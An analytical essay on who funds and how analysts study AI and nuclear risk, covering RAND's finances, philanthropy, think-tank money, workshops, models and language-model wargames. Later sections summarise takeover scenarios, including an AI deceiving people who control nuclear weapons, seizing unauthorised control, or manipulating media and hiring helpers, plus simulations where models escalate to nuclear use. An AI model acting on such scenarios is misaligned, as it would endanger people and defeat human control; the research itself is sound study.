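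Much of the Pentagon's money arrives in large blocks. In October 2024 the Air Force placed a one-year, $31.7 million order for RAND's "core plan" without competition, according to the contract database HigherGov. That is equivalent to more than half of the Air Force line in the table. Such an order pays for a year's programme of studies, so the contract doesn't show what any one study cost.

RAND's total excludes the money it passes on to subcontractors. It also excludes "RAND-initiated research", which RAND commissions from itself, presumably to avoid counting the same dollars twice.

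RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* give a higher figure for the same year, $555.7 million. They include about $30 million of investment returns and treat gifts differently. Nearly all of an unconditional promise of $10 million over five years, for example, counts as income in the year the donor makes it. Contributions are therefore $96.7 million in the accounts and $59.2 million in the public breakdown, so a figure for RAND's dependence on gifts is clear only if its source is given.

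The government's share of RAND's income depends on what is counted. According to the accounts, federal agencies provided 92 per cent of RAND's revenue from American contracts and grants. The 71 per cent is instead a share of all income, including gifts and foreign clients, after subtracting subcontracts.

RAND's 2025 accounts can be compared with those for 2024, though not line by line. Contracts and grants hardly changed, at $426.5 million in 2024 (after RAND corrected some errors) and $426.2 million in 2025. The federal share of American contracts and grants rose from 89 to 92 per cent. Contributions nearly tripled, from $32.7 million to $96.7 million. Some of that increase is money that RAND has yet to receive, and one donor, whom RAND does not name in the accounts, made about 68 per cent of the outstanding promises, or roughly $35 million.

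RAND also spent $69 million more on research in 2025 than in 2024. Its contracts and grants had not grown, so it drew more heavily on gifts, and its spending exceeded its unrestricted income by $13 million. *RAND Corporation*, a profile on the conservative watchdog website InfluenceWatch, reports that RAND later laid off staff, saying it was returning to the staffing levels of a few years earlier. An organisation can raise record sums and still have to cut jobs, because it can't freely use a gift for one research programme to cover a shortfall in another.

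### Research that no client ordered

In its FAQ, RAND says its research topics are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". It can use fees, gifts and investments to pay for research on other topics.

Many of RAND's federal contracts reimburse the cost of a study, including a share of overheads at rates RAND negotiates with the Pentagon. Some also add a fixed fee. A company would treat this fee as profit, but a nonprofit such as RAND has no shareholders, so it can save the money, spend it on buildings or fund its own research. If the fee were 5 per cent, twenty $1 million studies would leave RAND enough for another $1 million study on a subject of its choosing. Because the government would be paying indirectly for work it did not request, sponsoring agreements have to cover what a centre does with its retained earnings.

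Gifts are a larger source, but many come with conditions. Of the $96.7 million in contributions in 2025, RAND classed $71.9 million as restricted, meaning the donor had specified a purpose, a later period for using the money, or both. RAND says philanthropy lets it study questions that are too big, complex or new for its clients. That is a fair description of unrestricted gifts, but a restricted gift can be closer to a commission because the donor may have chosen the subject, even if RAND chooses the method and reaches its own conclusions.

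RAND also invests money that its trustees have set aside. It drew $10.7 million from these funds in 2025, up from $8.4 million the year before. RAND has more control over this income than over any other, but it equalled only about 2 per cent of the year's spending.

Donors have nevertheless changed how RAND is organised. In November 2024, RAND (2024) announced that a fundraising campaign had raised more than $466 million. During the campaign, RAND set up 18 centres, institutes and named posts, as well as the Global and Emerging Risks division, which does much of its AI work. At the end of the 2025 financial year, RAND held $18.6 million of donors' money reserved for that division, up from $8.6 million a year earlier. These are unspent balances, so the division's yearly budget could be much larger or smaller.

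### Which of RAND's funders care about AI and nuclear weapons

RAND has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, and it lists those that provided at least $100,000. Several government clients on the list have an obvious interest in AI or nuclear risk, including US Strategic Command and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's body for countering weapons of mass destruction. Both can commission work through the National Defense Research Institute, whose sponsors include the combatant commands and the defence agencies, according to RAND. The list also includes the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, but not the Department of Energy.

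On the private side, the relevant names fall under three headings:

- **Unrestricted gifts.** Longview, a grantmaker with a fund for nuclear weapons policy, appears here. So does the National Philanthropic Trust, for gifts that Coefficient Giving recommended. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of work on the dangers of advanced AI.
- **Directed gifts.** Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given heavily to AI safety, is in this group.
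- **Grantmakers.** Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Stanton Foundation both have a long record of supporting nuclear security research.

These names are weak evidence of what the money paid for, because RAND publishes neither the amount each donor gave nor the project each gift supported. A gift of $100,000 would be listed the same way as one of $30 million. Longview cares about AI in nuclear command, but its gift was unrestricted, so RAND can spend it on something else. Tallinn directed his gift to a purpose, but RAND does not specify it. Carnegie funds many subjects besides nuclear weapons. RAND also omits amounts and projects for its government clients, so Strategic Command may have paid for a study of AI in missile warning or for a routine review of staffing.

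Donor-advised funds make the list even harder to interpret. A donor pays into an account at a charity, takes a tax deduction and later recommends where the money should go. The charity then appears as the giver. RAND says Coefficient Giving recommended one set of gifts from the National Philanthropic Trust, but it lists other directed gifts from the trust without naming an adviser. It also names no adviser for gifts from Fidelity Charitable, Vanguard Charitable and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which all run donor-advised funds.

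Tax filings fill part of the gap, because American foundations must report their grants. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a summary of these filings, records $50.0 million in grants to RAND between 2020 and 2024. Nine grants from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024 made up $39.3 million of this, or 79 per cent. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has provided most of the money that Open Philanthropy directed. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, added $1.0 million in 2024. RAND's list for 2025 includes gifts recommended by Coefficient Giving but doesn't name Good Ventures, so a search for the foundation's name would wrongly suggest that this support had stopped.

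The filings omit individual donors and most government money, so the 79 per cent is a share of recorded grants only and represents a small fraction of RAND's income. But it does show that one source has dominated RAND's recent foundation money, much as one donor dominates its outstanding pledges. The source and the donor may or may not be the same.

### Grants for AI and nuclear work elsewhere

Few grants specifically fund work on AI and nuclear weapons. The clearest example is Longview's support for the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank behind the CATALINK crisis line. The institute's *IST Launching New Initiative with Support from Longview Philanthropy* (2024) announced the first grant on 1 November 2024, for research and wargames on how advanced AI might enter nuclear command, control and communications.

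The money paid for a workshop in April 2025 that brought together people from policy, the military and technology companies. On 11 December 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) announced additional funding for an executive committee and four working groups, on competition between states, views from outside the United States, the technology, and norms. The institute wants to reach the Pentagon, Strategic Command and the National Security Council, among others. Strategic Command can therefore be the client for one study of AI and an intended reader of another it did not pay for. Neither announcement gives an amount.

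The Future of Life Institute gave the Federation of American Scientists $1.5 million in 2024 for an 18-month project on how AI affects global risks, including nuclear war. The project also covers biological and cyber threats, so only part of the money is for nuclear work. The federation's Washington roundtable in February 2026 came out of this partnership. Carnegie Corporation has supported Firebreaks, another project on AI and nuclear risk.

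Open Philanthropy's grants were much larger but broader. In 2019 it launched Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology with $55 million over five years to study the security implications of AI and other technologies. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which covers 2015 to 2020, also lists a 2020 grant to RAND for Andrew Lohn's work on how far anyone can guarantee that an AI system will behave as intended. Other recipients included CSIS, Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, and CNAS, which received four grants. These grants paid for salaries and expertise that work on AI and nuclear weapons draws on, though not all of the money was for that work.

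Open Philanthropy was unusually candid about how it chose grants. It wanted to fund work that would improve the outcome of "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It also worried that grants might do harm, and gave an example. A $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 per cent chance of doing nothing has an expected benefit of 40 units (0.4 × 100), at $25,000 a unit. If the grant also has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, and the chance of doing nothing falls to 40 per cent, the expected benefit drops to 20 units (40 − 20) and the cost doubles to $50,000 a unit.

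This problem is acute for AI in nuclear command because CNA's team could not tell whether AI's overall effect would be good or bad. A donor who follows Open Philanthropy's method would probably rather fund research into that question than campaigns for a particular answer.

### Nuclear philanthropy after MacArthur

The MacArthur Foundation, once the largest private funder of nuclear security, withdrew from the field and made its final grants in 2023. Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, estimated at the time that MacArthur had supplied about 32 per cent of the field's private funding, and that its exit left the field with $30 million to $40 million a year.

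If both estimates are right, the field previously had $44 million to $59 million a year, including $14 million to $19 million from MacArthur. Ruhl warned that only the order of magnitude mattered. For comparison, the film *Oppenheimer* cost about $100 million to make, and RAND received $59.2 million in contributions in 2025 across all its subjects.

Newer figures from the remaining donors suggest that researchers want far more money than is available. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* describes the first funding round of the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of donors that Longview helped to found. Nearly 500 applicants sought funding, and the consortium judged more than $68 million worth of proposals promising but awarded only $5.4 million. It opened a second round in May 2026.

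These numbers are probably somewhat inflated. Longview is trying to attract donors, so it has a reason to show that many good projects need money, and it also decided which projects were promising. Researchers also ask for more when they expect to get less. But even if only a quarter of the $68 million deserved support, the round paid for less than a third of that quarter.

Longview's first priority is the effect of new military technology, particularly AI, on deterrence, so a nuclear specialist who lost MacArthur's support has a good reason to add AI to the next proposal. Sometimes this will lead an expert on missile warning to an AI question that needs that expertise. It may also produce a number of papers with AI in the title but little analysis of it.

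### Government and defence-industry money at think tanks

Independent think tanks get money from governments and defence companies as well as from foundations and rich individuals. The best attempt to count the government and defence money is *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), which covers 50 leading think tanks from 2019 to 2023. It comes from the Quincy Institute, itself a think tank, which argues for a less militarised American foreign policy. The institute's researchers started from a published ranking and replaced the foreign organisations in it with American ones that work on foreign policy. They then searched annual reports and donor lists for money from foreign governments, the US government, the 100 largest defence companies and nine other contractors. Where a think tank gave only a range, they used the lowest figure.

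They found:

- at least $1.49 billion from the US government, of which more than $1.4 billion went to RAND;
- more than $110 million from foreign governments and entities that they own;
- more than $34.7 million from defence companies.

Most of the government total went to RAND, so it is a poor guide to think tank funding in general. The other 49 think tanks received at most about $90 million between them over five years, or $18 million a year. RAND's $1.4 billion was also mostly payment for studies under contract, not donations. The figure is still a useful check on RAND's own accounts. It averages about $280 million a year, which is plausible next to the $334.2 million of federal revenue in 2025.

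Defence companies give think tanks only about $7 million a year, and three recipients get most of it. Over about five years, the Atlantic Council received $10.2 million, CNAS $6.6 million and CSIS $4.1 million, together 60 per cent of the total. The largest corporate donor, at $5.6 million, was Northrop Grumman, which is building the Air Force's next intercontinental missile and nuclear bomber. RAND refuses money from firms, or parts of firms, whose main business is supplying the Pentagon with equipment or services, so this conflict of interest hardly arises there.

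An update in 2026 extended the count to 75 foreign-policy think tanks. According to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*, they received more than $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024. The contractors' total includes $710,000 from MITRE, which doesn't sell weapons, and is $6.3 million without it. CNAS again came second, with $1.42 million.

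All these totals are minimums, because some think tanks don't disclose their funders. Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*, an article in Quincy's own magazine, reports that 30 of the 75 disclose nothing. In an example close to the nuclear field, it reports that CSIS has argued for Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield, while taking at least $250,000 each from Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX and other companies eligible to work on it. This is weak evidence of influence by itself, because a company may give to analysts who already agree with it. The 2025 brief stated that its data implied no causation, but the 2026 press release suggested that the funding "might explain" why many think tanks supported war with Iran. Finding out whether money changes what researchers write requires other kinds of evidence,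 such as interviews with them.

Quincy's method has a larger gap for AI and nuclear weapons. It leaves out foundations and individual donors, which the institute lacked the resources to count, so Longview, Coefficient Giving, Carnegie and Tallinn are missing. CNAS and CSIS appear in Quincy's figures as recipients of defence-industry money and on Open Philanthropy's list as recipients of AI grants. Either source alone gives a lopsided picture of their funding.

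### The case for private money, and the objection to it

Ruhl has made the best-known argument for spending private money in this field. The government already pays for plenty of nuclear research, through the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Strategic Command's network of universities, the weapons laboratories and the research centres, but in his view little of it aims to reduce the risk of nuclear war. He blames the incentives officials face in their own offices, not warmongering. The result is muddled work that mostly supports conventional wisdom and programmes that are already funded. Defence companies also pay for studies that favour their latest systems.

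This could happen with AI. An office buying software to summarise missile warnings will pay to find out whether the software works, but it has much less reason to pay for a study of whether the president would be safer without it. Private donors have no programme to protect, can wait longer than an election cycle for results, and can count the safety of Russians and Chinese as a benefit in its own right. James Scouras, an expert on nuclear war at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, agrees that philanthropy can challenge bad government policy. His support carries some weight because his laboratory depends on the Pentagon.

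Donors like to cite a success from 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up. Carnegie and MacArthur funded a task force whose work included a study by Ash Carter and others of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for Carter and his co-authors to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who then passed a law to pay for securing and dismantling the weapons. By 2013, Open Philanthropy reports, the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Nunn later called the study's effect on the senators "astounding". But Carter wrote, in an account Open Philanthropy quotes in a note, that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar plan. The study probably made the law better and faster, but it is harder to argue that there would have been no law without it.

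Ruhl's description of government research is also too sweeping. CNA's study, for example, was government-funded work on reducing nuclear risk. An arms control bureau has different incentives from an office that buys missiles. Founders Pledge, where Ruhl worked, raises money from donors for causes such as reducing nuclear risk, so his argument serves his employer's interests, just as MITRE's argument for FFRDCs serves MITRE's.

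The more serious objection is that private donors also narrow the agenda. Ruhl accepts much of this. He has pointed out that the large nuclear donors think alike, which leaves some important issues "doubly neglected", by both the government and philanthropy. He also observed that one wealthy person could double the field's private funding. He meant this as encouragement, but it implies that one person could also decide what half the field works on.

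Open Philanthropy's account of its own reasoning shows how a donor's philosophy can exclude a subject. Open Philanthropy cited the automation of nuclear command in the United States and Russia as an example of how even limited AI could cause a catastrophe. But it said in a note that it might not focus on this kind of risk, partly because philanthropy might have little effect on it and partly because even a large nuclear war might not matter much to the very long-term future. Someone who shares that outlook may find the reasoning sound, but it is irrelevant to an official who has to keep a warning system safe next year.

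Longview wants to influence the "small circle of decision-makers" on nuclear policy and their advisers, so it pays for proposals that officials could put into practice, talks between major powers, and training for people who may enter government. This is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but it seems less likely to help people who think deterrence itself is the problem, or who want to persuade the public before officials.

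The people who decide on grants know each other as well. Carl Robichaud, who runs Longview's nuclear programme, led Carnegie's grantmaking in nuclear security for more than a decade. His colleague Matthew Gentzel worked at OpenAI, at the Pentagon and for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and has written with Ruhl in favour of more nuclear philanthropy. Their experience surely helps them recognise good work, but it also means that the field's donors are unlikely to disagree with one another often.

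This objection is weaker at a large institution than at a small one. RAND's private funders in 2025 included the Charles Koch Foundation and the Smith Richardson Foundation as well as Coefficient Giving, and it has federal contracts to fall back on. A three-person project on AI and missile warning may depend on one grant. Its staff can't easily turn to another donor, because Longview often funds projects jointly with its partners to avoid duplication. That saves money, but it also means that a project rejected by one group may lose its chance of funding from several.

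## Doing the analysis without data on nuclear war

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war with each other. The United States used nuclear weapons in 1945 against Japan, which had none, and no country has used them in war since. Analysts therefore have no past cases from which to estimate the risk of such a war, but they still have to advise officials on whether, for example, software that sorts missile warnings makes one more likely.

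The absence of nuclear war since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power, sets only a loose limit on how high the yearly risk could have been. If the chance of nuclear war had been 3.8 per cent in each of those 77 years, the world would still have had a 5 per cent chance of avoiding one (0.962⁷⁷ ≈ 0.05). The record therefore makes only yearly risks above about 4 per cent look implausible. Analysts can't use it to distinguish between lower risks, even when the difference is large. A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent gives about a 5 per cent chance of war over the next fifty years, while 3.8 per cent gives about 86 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which someone studying a new technology can't assume.

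Near misses might add some data. Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* sets out the argument that the many moments when the Cuban Missile Crisis could have escalated are evidence of how likely deterrence is to fail. But that reading is disputable, because a false alarm that an officer caught in time can count as a near-disaster or as a sign that the safeguards work.

Analysts may have to use surrogate data, models and expert judgement where statistics are lacking, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). The National Academies also note that narrow questions are often easier to assess than the overall risk. Although nobody can test whether a president would believe a command system's communications, engineers can check that they work as intended.

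### Expert workshops

To run a workshop, an analyst picks a question and a future date, invites people who know different parts of the problem, gives them scenarios to argue about, and records where they agree and disagree. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with 2040 as the target date. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), the paper was part of Security 2040, a RAND project on long-term threats.

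Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica. They started from geopolitics, which the organisers considered more predictable than AI, and worked through four scenarios. In one, Russia gained a large nuclear advantage after an arms treaty collapsed. In another, Pakistan used tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian army withdraw. Nineteen people, including prominent AI researchers and weapons experts from the national laboratories, then met in San Francisco. Fifteen people attended the last meeting, in Arlington, where officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department's arms control bureau discussed what they would do about the problems raised at the first two. The bureau later commissioned the CNA study.

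Participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could badly damage strategic stability, but not on how or why. Geist and Lohn sorted their views into three camps:

- "Complacents" thought that the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance, such as telling real missile launchers from decoys, were too hard even for the AI of 2040.
- "Alarmists" thought AI might manage these tasks, or that rivals would believe it could, and wanted to keep it out of nuclear decisions.
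- "Subversionists" expected an enemy to trick the AI by hacking it, corrupting its training data or feeding it misleading inputs.

Subversion could lower or raise the risk of nuclear war. A country that is sure it can fool its rival's tracking software has less reason to fear for its missiles, but one that thinks it can fool its rival's warning software might be tempted to strike first.

The dispute over finding hidden launchers shows how much a workshop's conclusions depend on who takes part. One San Francisco group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a leading expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In this technique, one neural network learns to produce fakes that another can't detect, and the group expected states to use such methods to hide their launchers. The organisers might have recorded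 a consensus if they had grouped the participants differently.

Geist and Lohn also had firmer evidence than these opinions, from an earlier RAND model of attacks on mobile launchers. Even if the attacker has perfect information, a launcher can drive away while the missile is in flight. In the model, an attacker needed three large submarine-launched warheads with a ten-minute flight to be confident of destroying one launcher, but only one or two cruise missiles fired from close by. An agreement to keep such weapons at a distance could therefore reduce the danger even if tracking software became very good. This finding is more useful than the opinions because it identifies something governments could negotiate about, though I would not call it a prediction about AI.

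Geist and Lohn acknowledged weaknesses in their workshops. The AI engineers who came were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues, so the Complacents may have been underrepresented. In Arlington, the discussion of adversarial techniques ended without consensus, possibly because most people there didn't know the technical details. Younger participants also seemed more comfortable than older ones with letting a computer influence nuclear decisions. None of the participants had real data on nuclear war to learn from, a gap that Geist and Lohn noted would limit an AI adviser and already limits human learning.

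The research agenda that Hersman and colleagues published in April 2026 drew on five workshops, which had the more modest aim of setting priorities rather than forecasting. The priorities include how to assess the risks that AI adds to those of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and how to manage crises and deter attacks when both sides use AI. Competition between the United States and China is a particular concern. Setting priorities is probably a better use of experts than forecasting, because they are often good at spotting what they don't know. But people who study a subject for a living are biased towards recommending more research on it.

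### Commissioned foresight

The Subversionists' concern later became the subject of a RAND Europe study, *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, published on 29 September 2026. The British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office commissioned it to examine how attacks on military AI could affect strategic stability. In this kind of work, a client names a danger that hasn't yet occurred, and the analysts trace its possible consequences and recommend ways to make it less likely or less harmful.

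The study examines how attacks that disrupt, disable or manipulate AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure affect credibility, escalation, trust and attribution. Most research on military AI considers what happens when the systems work, so proposals for governing them rarely deal with sabotage.

Suppose someone corrupts the AI software a government uses to sort missile warnings. If the government finds out, it may stop trusting accurate warnings as well. Its rivals may wonder whether it could still retaliate. If the government can't tell who was responsible, it may blame the wrong country in the middle of a crisis. All of this could happen even if the AI isn't especially advanced, as long as people have come to rely on it.

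Foresight misleads mainly because of how its question is framed. An analyst asked how attacks on AI might undermine stability will find ways they might, because the job is to imagine them. The 2017 workshops had already identified a case with the opposite effect, in which the ability to fool an enemy's tracking software reassures the side that is trying to hide. A client should therefore also ask for stabilising cases and for some indication of which dangers are more likely. Otherwise it may get a list in which every danger looks equally urgent.

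### Scenario testing

Analysts use scenario tests to try to turn speculation into claims that can be proved wrong. They state a hypothesis, build the scenario most likely to refute it, and check that scenario against physical limits.

Michael Vermeer, who in 2024 had compared models for governing AI, proposed such a test of the claim that AI could cause human extinction. He carried it out with an engineer and a mathematician, and RAND published the results as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, as he explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, not whether it would want to.

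In the nuclear case they gave the AI nearly everything it could ask for, namely the ability to launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. Then they looked for a way in which this could kill every human being:

- *Explosions.* People are too numerous and too spread out for the warheads to hit them all.
- *Nuclear winter.* Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.
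- *Fallout.* There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

The team concluded that such a war would be cataclysmic but that some people would probably survive and could repopulate. Its standard for extinction was strict. For instance, a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population.

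The hypothesis held up less well for pathogens and greenhouse gases. Vermeer's team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality, though isolated communities would be hard to reach. Mass production of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the earth uninhabitable. The report called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable, but said AI's role was unclear. In every case the AI would need the goal of extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the means to keep operating without humans.

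*Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, an objection published by the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that the RAND team looked for the wrong event. Conquerors seldom kill everybody, because people surrender long before that. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could then kill the survivors by any method and over any length of time, so the number of warheads needed to kill everyone at once would not matter.

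A commenter on the post replied that this unfairly changes the standard, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to techniques capable of causing extinction. I think that was the study's aim, but the Observatory is right about what readers will want from it. Vermeer's calculation is a fairly good test of whether these weapons could kill everyone, but not of whether an AI with these weapons could end human control of the future, and he moves too quickly from the first question to general advice against halting AI development. The Observatory suggests that an AI might get people to stop resisting by hacking the media and manipulating their beliefs, or by hacking banks and hiring helpers with the money. It admits that this is speculative. Rotterdam is also a weak precedent for it, because the Dutch surrendered to an invading army.

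The extinction threshold is a distraction for a nuclear official. By the Observatory's account, the full report treats two routes to nuclear use as serious risks: an AI could deceive the people who have authority over the weapons, or gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems. Both matter a great deal even in a war that half of humanity survives, so a study that tests for extinction can meet its own standard and still obscure the finding that an official most needs.

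### Historical analogy

Because analysts can't observe the future, they often reason from historical cases. A careful analyst picks an episode, works out what caused its outcome, and checks that the same cause exists in the new case before applying the lesson, though it's tempting to go straight from the episode to the lesson.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply the method to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They worry that governments will take dangerous risks if they believe the first country to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They look for a remedy in the developments that made the Cold War rivalry more stable.

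The term "rideout" comes from nuclear planning, where a government with a secure second-strike capability can ride out an attack and decide afterwards how to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be in a similar position on AI. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, so that temporarily falling behind or suffering an attack would not be a disaster. Their strategy doesn't depend on winning the AI race or slowing it down.

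This borrows less from the nuclear age than proposals for an international inspectorate do. It keeps the idea that a secure country can safely wait, but leaves out the treaties and the counting of material, where Ankit Panda thought the nuclear comparison failed. The 2017 workshop participants had also agreed that nuclear non-proliferation rules could not be copied for military AI, because the technologies were too different.

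Still, the parallel may fail in at least three places. Everyone understands that submarines that survive an attack can punish the attacker, but a surviving data centre doesn't threaten anyone in particular. A rival's AI capabilities are also much harder to assess than the number of its submarines, so a country could be resilient without its opponent believing it. And if the first AGI gave its owner a decisive and permanent lead, more robust data centres would do little to help the country in second place. Frelinger and Mueller propose developing countermeasures to address this last problem, but whether they would work depends on the size of the lead, which we can't learn from the Cold War.

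A broader problem with learning from the Cold War is that it ended without a nuclear war, so every policy of the period looks as if it helped, including those that nearly led to disaster. Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* warns that treating the dangers of AI as if they were the sudden effects of a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. That criticism is aimed at slogans comparing AI to nuclear war, and it mostly doesn't apply to Frelinger and Mueller, because they want to calm an all-or-nothing race.

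### Formal models

Analysts who build a formal model have to write down every assumption. A decision tree is a simple example. In one built at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Red attacks Blue, and each side chooses at every branch whether to keep fighting with conventional forces, use nuclear weapons or give up. The tree uses Red's own estimates of what Blue will do. Some of the results are plausible, such as the finding that Red is more likely to use nuclear weapons if its assault stalls. A more contentious result is that a promise by Blue never to use nuclear weapons first makes Red more aggressive later in the conflict.

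Such results can't be better than the probabilities at the branches. A tree might require three things to happen in turn before nuclear use: an attack stalls, the attacker's leader orders a strike, and the officers obey. If each has a 30 per cent chance, the risk is 2.7 per cent (0.3³). At 50 per cent each, it's 12.5 per cent (0.5³), more than four times as high. Analysts can't determine from any dataset which of these is closer to the truth, yet both results look equally precise.

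RAND deals with the lack of data on nuclear war by claiming less for its newest model. *The RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk (ROMANCER)* (Geist, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that simulates a crisis between "agents", software representing the people or bodies making decisions. An analyst sets up the environment, specifies how each agent perceives and reacts to events, and runs the simulation. The analyst then changes an assumption or tries a different course of action and runs it again.

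Geist, who also co-wrote the 2018 workshop paper, and his colleagues intend the model to flag strategies that misperception or irrational decisions make more likely to cause escalation than they appear. For instance, a show of force might look safe until the analyst considers that an opponent could mistake it for preparation for an attack. The model isn't meant to predict what a given leader will do or how a given crisis will end, or to find good strategies.

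ROMANCER was inspired by a RAND system of the 1970s, but it focuses less on military operations and more on how people think and feel under pressure. This is sensible, since fear and misunderstanding are central to most accounts of how a nuclear war might start. It also makes the model harder to check, because a frightened leader's interpretation of ambiguous news can't be measured in the way a missile's range can.

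Simulation has advantages over older approaches. Wargames with human players are expensive and nobody can repeat them exactly, and game theory is hard to apply to more than two sides. With a simulation, two analysts who disagree can change the one assumption they disagree about and see whether it matters. RAND's list of Geist's publications, *Edward Geist*, includes a user guide to version 1.0, so people outside the project could do this too. However, the outputs that Geist and colleagues published are only notional. A commissioning office should be particularly wary of assuming that a strategy is safe because the model doesn't flag it, since the strategy may still be dangerous for a reason that nobody thought to program.

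### Simulated crises with language models

Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, as stand-ins for national leaders. The researcher writes descriptions of imaginary countries and a list of permitted actions, puts the models in charge of the countries, runs the crisis many times, and counts how often it escalates.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran an early and much simpler version of today's experiments. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries, whose histories and goals loosely resembled those of real ones. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack, and another model then described the consequences. The team ran each of five models ten times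 in each of three situations (neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack), for a total of 150 simulations.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. For GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, nuclear attacks made up between 0.13 and 0.21 per cent of all actions, depending on the scenario. Because each simulation involved hundreds of actions, GPT-3.5 averaged roughly one nuclear attack per run. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm, used nuclear weapons in about 7 per cent of its actions, or around 20 times per run. It gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its justification for one attack.

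Rivera and colleagues also gave each country a daily escalation score. A peaceful action counted −2, a violent one 28 and a nuclear one 60, so thirty peaceful actions offset one nuclear strike. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. The paper reports this as a 256 per cent increase, but the increase is 156 per cent, since the final score is 256 per cent of the starting one. Scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a day without an obvious trigger. The choice of weights is a judgement, and the team also tried two other scoring systems.

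These models are all long out of date, and Rivera and colleagues presented the study as a proof of concept. The researchers suspected the models escalated because scholars of international relations have written far more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, but they didn't test this.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, used newer models and a much richer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

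On every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally turning into something more extreme, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident.

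At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent the crisis reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use or beyond | Strategic threat or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
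| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes all-out wars caused by the accident rule, so a journalist working from the table alone could wrongly report that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. Each model played 14 sides (12 against the others and both sides of the game against itself), so 14 per cent means two cases and 7 per cent means one. In both of its cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of nuclear action, which the accident rule then raised. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but he makes clear in the main text that the only deliberate choice was Gemini's.

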